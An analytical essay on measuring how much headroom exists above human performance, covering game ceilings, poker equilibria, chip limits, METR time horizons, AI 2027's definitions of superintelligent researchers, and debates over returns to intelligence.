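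Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried to find out how much of their earlier improvement came from the data and how much from the model. They first adjusted GraphCast and left the starting conditions unchanged, which reduced the forecast error about as much as adjusting the starting conditions had. Combining the two adjustments in different proportions gave similar results, so they could not tell the source of the improvement from its size.

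They then used Pangu-Weather as a referee, accepting a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts. If it didn't, they could change only GraphCast. The gap between the two models' average improvement from the same starting conditions shrank from 64% to 10%, and GraphCast's forecasts, with its own corrections included, improved about as much as before. The changes that passed this test are more likely to be real corrections to the data. But both models learned from ERA5, so a change that only compensates for a mistake they share could still look like a correction to the data.

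## AI research and software, where no ceiling is known

Nobody has defined a perfect AI researcher, whereas a perfect forecaster is easy to define as someone who knows every true probability. AI researchers try to build systems that are more capable, cheaper or safer, and no rule or theorem sets a limit on how good such a system can be.

The methods used for games and forecasts each need something that AI research lacks. Tablebases depend on rules that give every position a fixed value, but the value of a research idea changes with the computers and data available to test it. Handicap games need two players in the same contest, and a best response in poker needs an agreed payoff, but research groups choose different problems and disagree about what a result is worth. A proved bound, such as the linear-time limit for minimum spanning trees, applies only to a precisely stated task.

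Because AI research has no known ceiling, people indirectly estimate how far AI could surpass human researchers from the length of the tasks AI can finish, the share of research work it completes, the differences between human researchers, and rough physical limits. Only some kinds of software have a true ceiling, which is set by the hardware they run on.

### Code and the speed of a chip

Every chip has a peak speed, the largest number of arithmetic operations it can do per second. Suppose a chip's peak is 100 trillion operations per second, and a program multiplies two 10,000 by 10,000 tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about 2 trillion operations, so no program that uses it can finish in less than 0.02 seconds. If the best human programmer's version takes 0.04 seconds and an AI's takes 0.025, then with this method the human's version could be at most 2 times faster, and the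 AI's at most 1.25 times faster.

Peak speed is often too high a ceiling because the chip also has to fetch numbers from memory. If the memory delivers 10 trillion numbers per second and a calculation uses each number only once, the chip will run at no more than a tenth of its peak, however good the code is.

The ceiling also applies only to a fixed calculation. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method for multiplying tables of numbers with fewer operations. One round of it reduces the work by about an eighth, so a program could finish in less than 0.02 seconds without exceeding the chip's peak. Developers training an AI model care about the model's quality and can change almost the whole calculation.

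*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports a pilot with a task of this kind. Participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a script that trains an existing model further, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot compares two assistants, but measuring headroom would also require knowing the script's shortest possible running time, which nobody can calculate while participants are free to change the training method.

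### Task length

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
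2. The AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time.
4. The human time at which the curve passes through 50% is the time horizon.

In a simplified version of the curve, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*), where *t* is the time a human takes and *h* is the horizon. A system with an 8-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of 2-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The formula doesn't include the system's own working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's.

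The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The human testers have about five years of relevant experience on average but little background on the particular project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system could replace an experienced employee for a day. A task also counts as long only if it can't easily be split up, so METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

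*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour.

### Why human time becomes hard to read

Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. At that point, a scale based on human time becomes less meaningful. The forecasting group AI Futures (2025) expects AI systems eventually to outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite. A system slightly better than the testers and one a thousand times better could then have the same horizon. The measure tracks progress towards the testers' level, but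 it cannot show a large margin above that level or how much headroom exists. The testers are also skilled professionals, not necessarily the best in the world.

People fail at long tasks too, which the 50% threshold ignores. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest task at which a model succeeds more often than the human testers. That length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. This measure is better for judging when AI matches the testers, but it becomes infinite once the model is more reliable than they are at every length, so it stops being useful even sooner than the 50% horizon.

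The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Difficulty barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again or rises more steeply for tasks longer than those tested.

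Measurements become less certain as tasks get longer. METR's earlier test had 31 tasks that would take people eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest. METR warns that this test is unreliable above 16 hours. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for older models changed less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which spans about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

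The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several ways of handling uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For example, an error that doubled the estimated human time for every task would double every horizon but leave the growth rate unchanged. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

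If METR gave the longest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and both recent horizons and the growth rate would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR, and AI Futures also suspects it.

### Tasks that are hard to score

Tests that use tasks with checkable answers may overstate the abilities of AI systems. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest when a program can check them, so models may be strongest where METR's tests work best. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments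 and did worse than people.

Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. These tests can show when models fall short of human judgement, but they can't easily show how far models exceed it, because people decide which answers are good. The doctors in Manheim's example would have the same trouble judging a program that detects cancers they can't.

### The share of research work completed

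A company can also measure how much of its own work AI finishes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 25% for code that serves models to users up to 79% for monitoring training runs.

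These tasks are closer to real research than METR's, and they give a shorter time horizon. A system that finishes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of at most a few hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Horizons on METR's scale, estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

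Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is real, but much of it is predictable from METR's own description of its tasks. The tasks are self-contained, while real work depends on past conversations and familiarity with a large body of code. METR also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

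The share of work completed can never exceed 100%, but that limit is only a test ceiling, like full marks on a multiplication test. Researchers also decide which tasks to hand over, so the share can change even when ability doesn't. Suppose that monitoring and serving code were the only two types of work. An average of 46% would mean that about 39% of the tasks were monitoring. If researchers then handed over equal numbers of each, the average would rise to 52% with no improvement in the agents. It could also fall if researchers began to trust the agents with harder problems. Spending matters too, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents.

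Another approach is to measure how much AI speeds up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this using unusual access to the company. Newsroom America describes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

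Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up research, assuming that researchers still need the same steps. If a tenth of their time goes on something AI can't accelerate, then completing everything else instantly would make research only ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) point out in *Takeoff Forecast* that an AI with much better judgement about which experiments to run could run fewer of them. Even if half the work is running experiments and AI does nothing to accelerate it, research could still more than double in speed, because each experiment would yield more information. The ceiling on research speed therefore depends on how good that judgement could become.

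### How AI 2027 defines a superintelligent researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote their forecast for AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025. Since they had no ceiling to refer to, they defined skill above the human level by stretching the differences between people:

- A superhuman AI researcher can do the job of the best human AI researcher, 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers.
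- A superintelligent AI researcher has the same speed and numbers but is also more skilled. Its lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median researcher at the same company.
- An artificial superintelligence meets a similar standard at every cognitive task, with the median taken across each whole profession.

In one survey, researchers asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher, compared with everyone being at the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. For choosing and interpreting experiments alone, it was 3.25 times. The researchers measure these leads as ratios, so doubling a lead means squaring the ratio.

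The forecast assumes that skill follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation multiplies skill by the same factor. In a company of 1,000 researchers, the best should be about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. If that researcher is 3.25 times as good as the median researcher at choosing experiments, each standard deviation multiplies skill by about 1.46. The superintelligent researcher is 6.2 standard deviations above that, or about 9.3 above the median.

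| Researcher | Standard deviations above the median | Skill compared with the median | Skill compared with the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.25 | 1 |
| Best of a million | 4.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Best of a billion | 6.0 | 9.9 | 3.0 |
| Superintelligent researcher | 9.3 | 34 | 10.6 |

On this curve, about one person in 10^20 would be as good as the superintelligent researcher, but only about 10^11 people have ever lived. The definition still works as a ratio, because the factor of 10.6 does not depend on the company's size. But the standard deviations no longer describe any population, and no human data can confirm that the curve keeps its shape that far out.

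Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that with a thousand or a million Earths, someone might exist who is about 10 times better than today's best researcher, but their own assumptions imply a smaller gain. Drawing from a million companies instead of one would produce a researcher only about 3 times better. AI companies hire from a wider field, where ability may rise more steeply with rank. If the field has 100,000 researchers and, as they guess, the median researcher at a leading company is 3 to 10 times as good as the median worldwide, a million Earths would produce someone about 4 to 7 times better than today's best.

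### Does the scale continue upward?

Chess is a rough test, because Elo differences also represent ratios. The median rating in Ben-Moshe and Genesove's recent tournament data was 1928, and Carlsen's peak was 2882, which is 954 points higher. By the same rule, a superintelligent chess player would need to be another 1,908 points above Carlsen's peak, at 4,790. The best engines are rated around 3,650, in a different rating pool, and Regan's argument implies a ceiling in the 3800s if Stockfish is as hard to beat as it looks. A player who met the definition might therefore be impossible, though extrapolations of draw rates don't rule one out.

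Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research is different because the best researchers are spread out in ability instead of bunched just below some limit. They apply a version of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By analogy, the best possible human might be as far above today's top researchers as those researchers are above their ordinary peers. They call this "highly speculative".

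Lindy's law works when an observer arrives at a random moment in something's lifetime. There is no similar reason to think that the best humans stand at a random point between ordinary skill and the ceiling. Tinsley was far ahead of other checkers players, yet his results against Chinook suggest headroom of only a few hundredths of a point per game. A wide spread in skill among the best people is decent evidence that they haven't reached a limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is.

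Their larger claim is that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best people at selecting experiments. Avoiding failures would provide only part of that gain. If one in ten of the best researcher's experiments produces something useful, never choosing a failure would make that researcher only 10 times faster. The remaining factor of 100 would have to come from experiments that each achieve far more. This is possible because some ideas in AI have been worth thousands of ordinary ones, but a survey of colleagues at one company cannot measure how many such ideas remain.

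The same assumption determines when the forecast has AI reaching each level. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that every doubling of total research effort improves AI researchers by the same factor. In their example, it takes 10 years of human research to build an AI as good as the median researcher and 15 years, or 1.5 times as much, to match the best. Two more jumps of that size bring the total to 15 × 1.5², or about 34 years, so the superintelligent researcher arrives 19 years after the superhuman one if people do all the work. The 80% interval for that gap runs from 2.3 to 380 years. Hex is a reason for caution about this extrapolation, because the steady improvement of Jones's programs didn't show how close they were to perfect play.

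### Research taste in the AI Futures model

The later AI Futures model, which Kokotajlo and Lifland helped build, treats research as two separate skills, coding and "research taste". Taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In this model, a superhuman researcher now has taste equal to the best human's, while a superintelligent researcher is still defined as having twice the best researcher's lead over the median.

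For taste, the model again starts from the ratio between top and median researchers. It then uses how quickly AI systems have crossed the human range on other measures to estimate how fast AI taste improves. Ideas also become harder to find as research advances, which works against that improvement. The balance between these two effects determines whether AI can keep accelerating research through better taste, without more computing power or better coding.

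In the median case it can't. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the last. Suppose the first doubling takes one year:

| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings, about a thousandfold | Time for endless doublings |
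|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 120% | 26 years | No limit |

In the fast case, the calculated speed of progress becomes infinite after 3.3 years. Real progress can't become infinitely fast, and the model includes limits of intelligence that progress approaches but never passes. AI Futures left these limits out when it calculated the percentages, on the grounds that they usually have little effect before superintelligence. That is reasonable if the ceiling is far away, but the model assumes where the ceiling is, so its output can't be evidence for the ceiling's location.

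### Davidson's estimate of the limits of software

Tom Davidson has tried to estimate how far away such limits are. In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, the unit is effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. Software that reaches the same result with half the arithmetic doubles it. The estimate has five steps, each in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

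1. A person's brain does the equivalent of about 10^24 arithmetic operations while learning over a lifetime.
2. GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would need about 10^29 operations to train if it were as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.
3. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as many, which leaves at least 5 orders of magnitude for better software.
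4. The brain isn't the limit either. People spend little of their lives in focused study, could learn from better material, and have brains that evolution shaped under biological constraints. Davidson puts the further room at 4 to 12 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13. Software alone could then multiply effective compute by about ten trillion.

The top of the range is 100 million times the bottom, and most of that uncertainty comes from step 4, which depends on judgement. Davidson and colleagues call the work a rough research note and acknowledge that an operation in GPT-6 might be more or less useful than one in the brain. Step 2 also relies on a guess about how much arithmetic GPT-6 needs. If the real figure were ten times lower, the total would fall by one order of magnitude.

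Another objection to Step 1 is that the 10^24 figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure a child's brain starts with. An AI that had to discover an equally good structure would need far more computing. Reuse weakens this objection somewhat, because developers have to find a good design only once and can then use it for every later model.

Although the paper is about physical limits, only its estimate for chips starts from a law of physics. Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which allows at most 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If each arithmetic operation erases about 10 bits, a chip could do 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10^13, so their efficiency could improve by about 6.5 orders of magnitude. A computer that never erased information could in principle exceed this limit. The software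 estimate is based on the brain instead.

Other modellers have chosen very different limits. Kokotajlo and Lifland report that GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, caps software at 10,000 times today's efficiency by default, while Davidson's earlier model allows a trillion times. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's cap far too low, but the two limits differ by a factor of 100 million and nobody has an observation that would settle the disagreement.

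Even an exact cap on effective compute would not establish a ceiling on research skill. Converting 13 orders of magnitude into a margin over human researchers would require a curve relating computing power to skill at AI research, like Jones's curve for Hex. METR's time horizons stop being informative at about the point where that curve would have to begin.

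## From measured headroom to forecasts of superhuman margins

Nobody has a curve that converts better software into skill at AI research, so forecasts of how far AI will surpass people have to extrapolate from tasks with a measured or estimated ceiling. Those tasks differ in how much headroom they have and in how certain that headroom is.

### The cases side by side

The table gives poker losses in big blinds per hand.

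| Task | Kind of ceiling | Best humans | Best AI | How sure the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Exact: a draw | Tinsley, perhaps 0.03 points per game below it | At the ceiling | Ceiling certain, Tinsley's gap rough |
| Chess, up to six pieces | Exact: tablebases | About 1% blunders when half the moves are blunders | One error in 29,000 four-piece positions after a small search | Good, but the positions differ |
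| Chess, whole game | Estimated: in the 3800s if Stockfish is hard enough to exploit | Peak rating of 2882 | About 3650, in another rating pool | Ceiling uncertain by hundreds of points or more |
| Go | Unknown | At least 7 points per game below it | Ahead of people, but loses to trained attackers | A minimum from three games, no maximum |
| Limit hold'em | Equilibrium, almost computed | Strong amateurs lose 0.087 to it | Within 0.001 of it | AI figure exact, professionals unmeasured |
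| No-limit hold'em | Equilibrium, not computed | Four professionals lost 0.147 to Libratus | Distance unknown | Human figure is a minimum, give or take 0.039 |
| Minimum spanning trees | Proved: linear time | Within a constant factor since 2002 | The same, now with a proof | Certain, except for the constant |
| Unit distances | Proved maximum exponent of 1.333 | Exponent approaching 1 | 1.014, after human refinement | Both limits proved, the true value between them unknown |
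| Weather | Estimated: about two weeks | Human-built physics models, about 10 days | Ahead of those models up to ten days | Limit disputed |
| World events | Noise ceiling, unknown | Brier score of 0.081 | About level | Parity likely, headroom anywhere from 0 to 0.081 |
| AI research | None known | No agreed measure | Half of 27-hour tasks with checkable answers | Poor |

These units don't convert into one another. For some games, a rough common measure is the score per game that the best human could expect against the best machine. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about 0.01 against an engine rated 3650, while Tinsley might have scored 0.47 against a perfect checkers player. A forecaster who estimated the headroom in one game from the other would be badly wrong, even though both use the same board.

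The figure for AI research is weak partly because the people who set METR's scale are not the best researchers.

### When a method carries over

A method that works for one task carries over fully to another only if the new task has three features:

- **A checkable optimum.** Someone can show that a performance is the best possible, or at least prove a limit. Diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images, lacks this. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, researchers typically grade individual experts against the pooled opinion of several, so nobody can score better than the panel.
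- **A stable scale of skill.** The scale ranks performers in the same order whichever tests they take. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* placed people and AI models on one scale of benchmark difficulty. When the lab included tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, average humans came out above experts in the field.
- **A payoff that does not saturate.** Better performance keeps earning a better result. Go scores have this feature, because a stronger player can win by more points or give a larger handicap. Results between top chess engines lack it, because nearly every game ends in a draw.

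Few open-ended tasks have all three:

| Task | Checkable optimum | Stable scale | Payoff keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a fixed calculation on one chip | A hardware limit | Running time | Until the limit |
| Finding mathematical constructions | Where someone has proved a bound | Size or count | Until the bound |
| Reading medical images | Only by checking what later happened to patients | Error rate | No, it stops at zero errors |
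| Forecasting events | No | Partly, since questions differ | No, it stops at the noise ceiling |
| AI research | No | Only until AI matches the people who set the scale | Probably |
| Running a company | No | No, since profits also depend on luck and the market | Yes |

Only the least open-ended tasks meet the conditions. Handicaps apply to the widest range of tasks, because they need only two sides attempting the same thing and an adjustable head start. A test could give a human team extra people or weeks until its results are as good as an AI system's. This would measure the margin, as handicap stones do in Go, and give a minimum for the headroom. It would still need judges who can tell which result is better.

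### Counting levels of skill

Games also differ in how many levels of skill they contain. In The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014), the backgammon writer Bill Robertie described a way to count them. His method starts with the best player in the world, then finds someone that player beats 75% of the time, then someone the second player beats 75% of the time, and so on down to an absolute beginner. Robertie calls the number of steps the game's complexity number. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) defines a game's depth as the length of the longest sequence of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time.

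| Game | Robertie's count (75% steps) | Cauwet and colleagues' depth (60% steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 40 | At least 40 |
| Chess | 14 | At least 16 |
| Checkers | 8 | At least 8 |
| Backgammon | 8 | At least 4 |

The two columns can't both be right for chess. A 75% score corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points and a 60% score to a gap of 70, so the same range of players should contain about 2.7 times as many of the smaller steps. Robertie's 14 steps at 75% should therefore become about 38 at 60%, but the table gives 16. Cauwet and colleagues' figures for Go on a 9×9 board are also inconsistent. Programs there span about 2,200 rating points, which is about 31 levels by their own formula, but they report 14.

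The gap between Go and chess may also come from defining classes by different win rates. Cauwet and colleagues cite an estimate that sorts European Go players into 13 classes, each beating the next 75% of the time. They convert this to 35 classes at 60%, then round up to 40 because the original estimate used only whole ranks. Robertie's figure of 14 for chess uses 75% steps, so on that scale the two games have about the same number of classes. The figure of 40 is therefore poor evidence that there is nearly three times as much to learn in Go as in chess.

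Game length also changes the count. If a player wins 60% of single games and there are no draws, they win about 73% of best-of-nine matches. Treating a best-of-nine match as one contest therefore makes the ladder about two and a half times as long, even though the players' skill hasn't changed. Robertie tried to make games comparable by choosing contests that last four to five hours, which for backgammon means a match to 25 points. A count based on shorter matches would be lower.

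The ladder also ends at the best player so far. Engines added about four steps to the chess ladder, though the rules stayed the same. The count can stop growing while play is still improving, because two players who draw 95% of their games can never be a step apart, however much more accurate one of them is.

One way to avoid depending on existing players is to allow every possible strategy. Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007) did this with the range of skill, which is the length of the longest list of strategies in which each one beats all those below it by at least a set amount. In *On Range of Skill*, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen (2008) showed that this length is between 104,615 and 131,840 for tic-tac-toe when the higher strategy must win every time, whoever starts.

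Most adults can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so the headroom above human play is zero. The huge number comes from strategies that no sensible person would use. Cauwet and colleagues describe a way to build such a ladder in a longer game. Each player has a number, which it encodes in its first few moves, and the player with the higher number then resigns. Every player on this ladder is terrible at the game but reliably beats the next one.

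The range of skill was designed to bound how many rounds a particular algorithm needs to solve a game, and it is loose even for that purpose. On a simplified form of limit hold'em, the algorithm needed 298 rounds, while Hansen and colleagues proved that the bound is at least 294,000. For comparing people with machines, a count of levels is useful only when it specifies the players, the length of the contest and the size of each step.

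### How long machines took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, found that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to champion level (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). The count runs from 1957, when a program was rated about 800, to 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 and passed the highest rating any person has held. The starting point is uncertain because it comes from a chart without a stated source. The count doesn't end with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov because winning one match does not prove a higher rating.

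| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to above the best human, 1957–2006 | About 49 |
| Checkers | Beginner to about the best human, around 1956–1994 | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to above the best human, before 1987–2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to strong professional, 1998–2018 | About 20 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained to trained human | 3 |

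The checkers dates come from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), and the Go dates come from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) uses DeepMind's AlphaStar, which beat a leading professional 5–0 at the video game in 2018. That result depends on how fast the program may issue commands. The photograph figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). It covers a narrower range, and machines had needed more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person.

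Chess engines kept improving about as fast after they surpassed humans. They gained about 2,100 rating points in the 49 years up to 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 by July 2020, or 47 a year. On a different rating list, Stockfish gained 272 points between late 2018 and 2026. The early ratings are too uncertain for an exact comparison, but nothing in them suggests that progress changed when engines reached the human champion's level.

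Checkers programs took a similar time to cross the human range, but 13 years after reaching Tinsley's level they had solved the game, and no program could do better against perfect play. After that, programs could improve only by beating weaker players more often. The decades spent crossing the human range are therefore weak evidence of how much room lies above it.

Language models moved through the range of human ability much faster on written tests. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that on technical and scientific benchmarks they passed average people in December 2022, skilled people from other fields in February 2024 and experts in the field in May 2025. Its trend reaches the level of top performers, such as Fields medallists, in October 2027. The first three crossings span 29 months, but the scale starts with an average adult rather than a beginner, and most groups of people had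 only two to four scores each.

The lab's later analysis, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), replaced the single scale with four. By September 2026, models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning and about level with skilled generalists on long computer tasks. They were still below experts on abstract puzzles, but were projected to reach expert level in spring 2027. Four of the ten runs placed people differently on the scale for long computer tasks, which moved the projected dates. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, likewise describe models as overtaking people rapidly but unevenly, with people still ahead on long-horizon reliability and genuinely new problems.

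For these reasons, crossing time is a poor measure of the width of the human range. Crossing time also depends on how much money, computing power and data developers put in, and these were far greater in 2024 than in 1974.

### Three questions for a forecast

A forecast of superhuman performance has to answer three separate questions:

- How much skill is possible above the best people?
- How much does extra skill change outcomes?
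- How fast will systems climb?

Ladders and ceilings help answer the first question, payoffs the second, and crossing times and growth rates the third. Forecasts go wrong when they use the answer to one question in place of the answer to another.

Chess between engine-assisted players shows that large headroom in skill can produce only a small margin in results. Some estimates put perfect play more than a thousand rating points above today's engines. Yet in correspondence tournaments where 98% of games are draws, a player who won all the others would average only 0.51 points per game.

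In limit hold'em, chance can hide a difference in skill over a small number of hands. Cepheus won 0.087 big blinds per hand from the strongest visitors to its website, a comfortable margin by poker standards, but a single hand's result has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. After 100 hands, Cepheus would be 8.7 big blinds ahead on average, with a standard deviation of 50, so it would be ahead only about 57% of the time. After 10,000 hands, its average lead would be 870 big blinds, with a standard deviation of 500, and it would be ahead about 96% of the time.

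In *Measuring Skill and Chance in Games*, Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) found the best-fitting player ratings for each game and compared how widely they spread. Poker players' ratings were about as spread out as chess ratings would be if coin flips decided three out of four chess games. A chess player rated 200 points above an opponent normally scores 0.76 per game on average, but would score about 0.57 with that many coin flips.

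Small differences in skill can also matter a lot. In Go without handicaps, a perfect player who gained half a point more than an otherwise equal opponent would win every game. The effect of superhuman skill on the world therefore depends on how often a decision repeats, how much chance affects each result and whether the payoff is capped.

### The argument that people are far below the ceiling

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence by putting a "village idiot" and Einstein at opposite ends of it. On a scale that also includes mice and all possible minds, he argues, the two are almost at the same point, with a great deal of room above both.

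Biology offers one reason to expect headroom above human performance. *Plenty of room above us* points out that evolution limited human ability partly through constraints unrelated to thinking, such as slow neurons and a skull that must fit through the birth canal. A contributor to *Why do people think humans are stupid* argues that, in evolutionary terms, people built civilisations almost as soon as the smartest of them could, so humans are probably about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build one.

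AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* lists several tasks in which machines took decades to cross the human range, though it warns that most of its examples are board games. The board game record contradicts some people's prediction that AI will go from the level of a dull person to that of a genius almost at once. *The range of human intelligence* also explains how nearly identical brains can perform so differently. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse without showing that the machine was easy to design. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* therefore rejects the argument that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are so similar.

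Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) finds mutations an incomplete explanation, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. It suggests that comparing mice with people may not make sense for every task. A mouse can't play chess at all, and some people play about as badly as possible, so the human range in chess may start at the lowest level of skill and cover almost the whole scale.

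These objections concern the width of the human range. They don't refute Yudkowsky's claim about the room above it, a question AI Impacts explicitly sets aside. The best reply to that claim is that each task's ceiling would still limit a mind far above Einstein's. Such a mind would gain nothing over a person at tic-tac-toe, probably a few hundredths of a point per game over Tinsley at checkers, and an unknown amount at forecasting elections. The biological argument makes large headroom likely for tasks that depend on speed, memory and the number of things a mind can consider at once, but it doesn't show in advance which tasks those are or how much headroom any of them has.

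### The argument that long horizons limit returns to intelligence

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing*, argued that extra intelligence pays off less as plans reach further into the future. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Predicting further ahead requires more skill and data, but it also meets more uncertainty that no skill can remove.
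2. Beyond some horizon, even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, as with the weather.
3. Running a company or a country means choosing strategies that pay off only after years, in a world of many unpredictable people.
4. Superhuman intelligence should therefore help much more with engineering, where someone can test a result soon after it is finished, than with long-term strategy.

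Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one run by an AI and the other by a person with AI engineers and advisers, and expect the first to have little or no advantage. The comparison matters for forecasts because an AI's margin over unaided people may be much larger than its margin over people with good tools. Correspondence chess gives their view some support, since people using engines rarely lose to one another. But Barak and Edelman also note that teams of a person and an engine used to beat engines alone, and that such contests faded, presumably because the person no longer contributed anything.

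Barak and Edelman draw evidence from human careers, using the scores of Swedish men in army entrance tests. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, economists 1.0, chief executives of large companies 0.85 and members of parliament 0.7. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

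The same data also fit a different interpretation. Chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored about 0.4, those at firms with 25 to 249 employees 0.6, and those at firms with 250 or more 0.85, so the more consequential jobs went to people with higher scores. Boards also choose leaders for experience, connections and willingness to do the job, and medical schools select directly on exams. A comparison within the human range can't show what happens far above it.

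Readers of the essay raised two further objections. One pointed out that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy with a large advantage, while the essay would have to rule out all of them. Another objected that science and engineering also depend on long-term plans. Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If AI is good at such work, a long horizon alone does not rule out an advantage.

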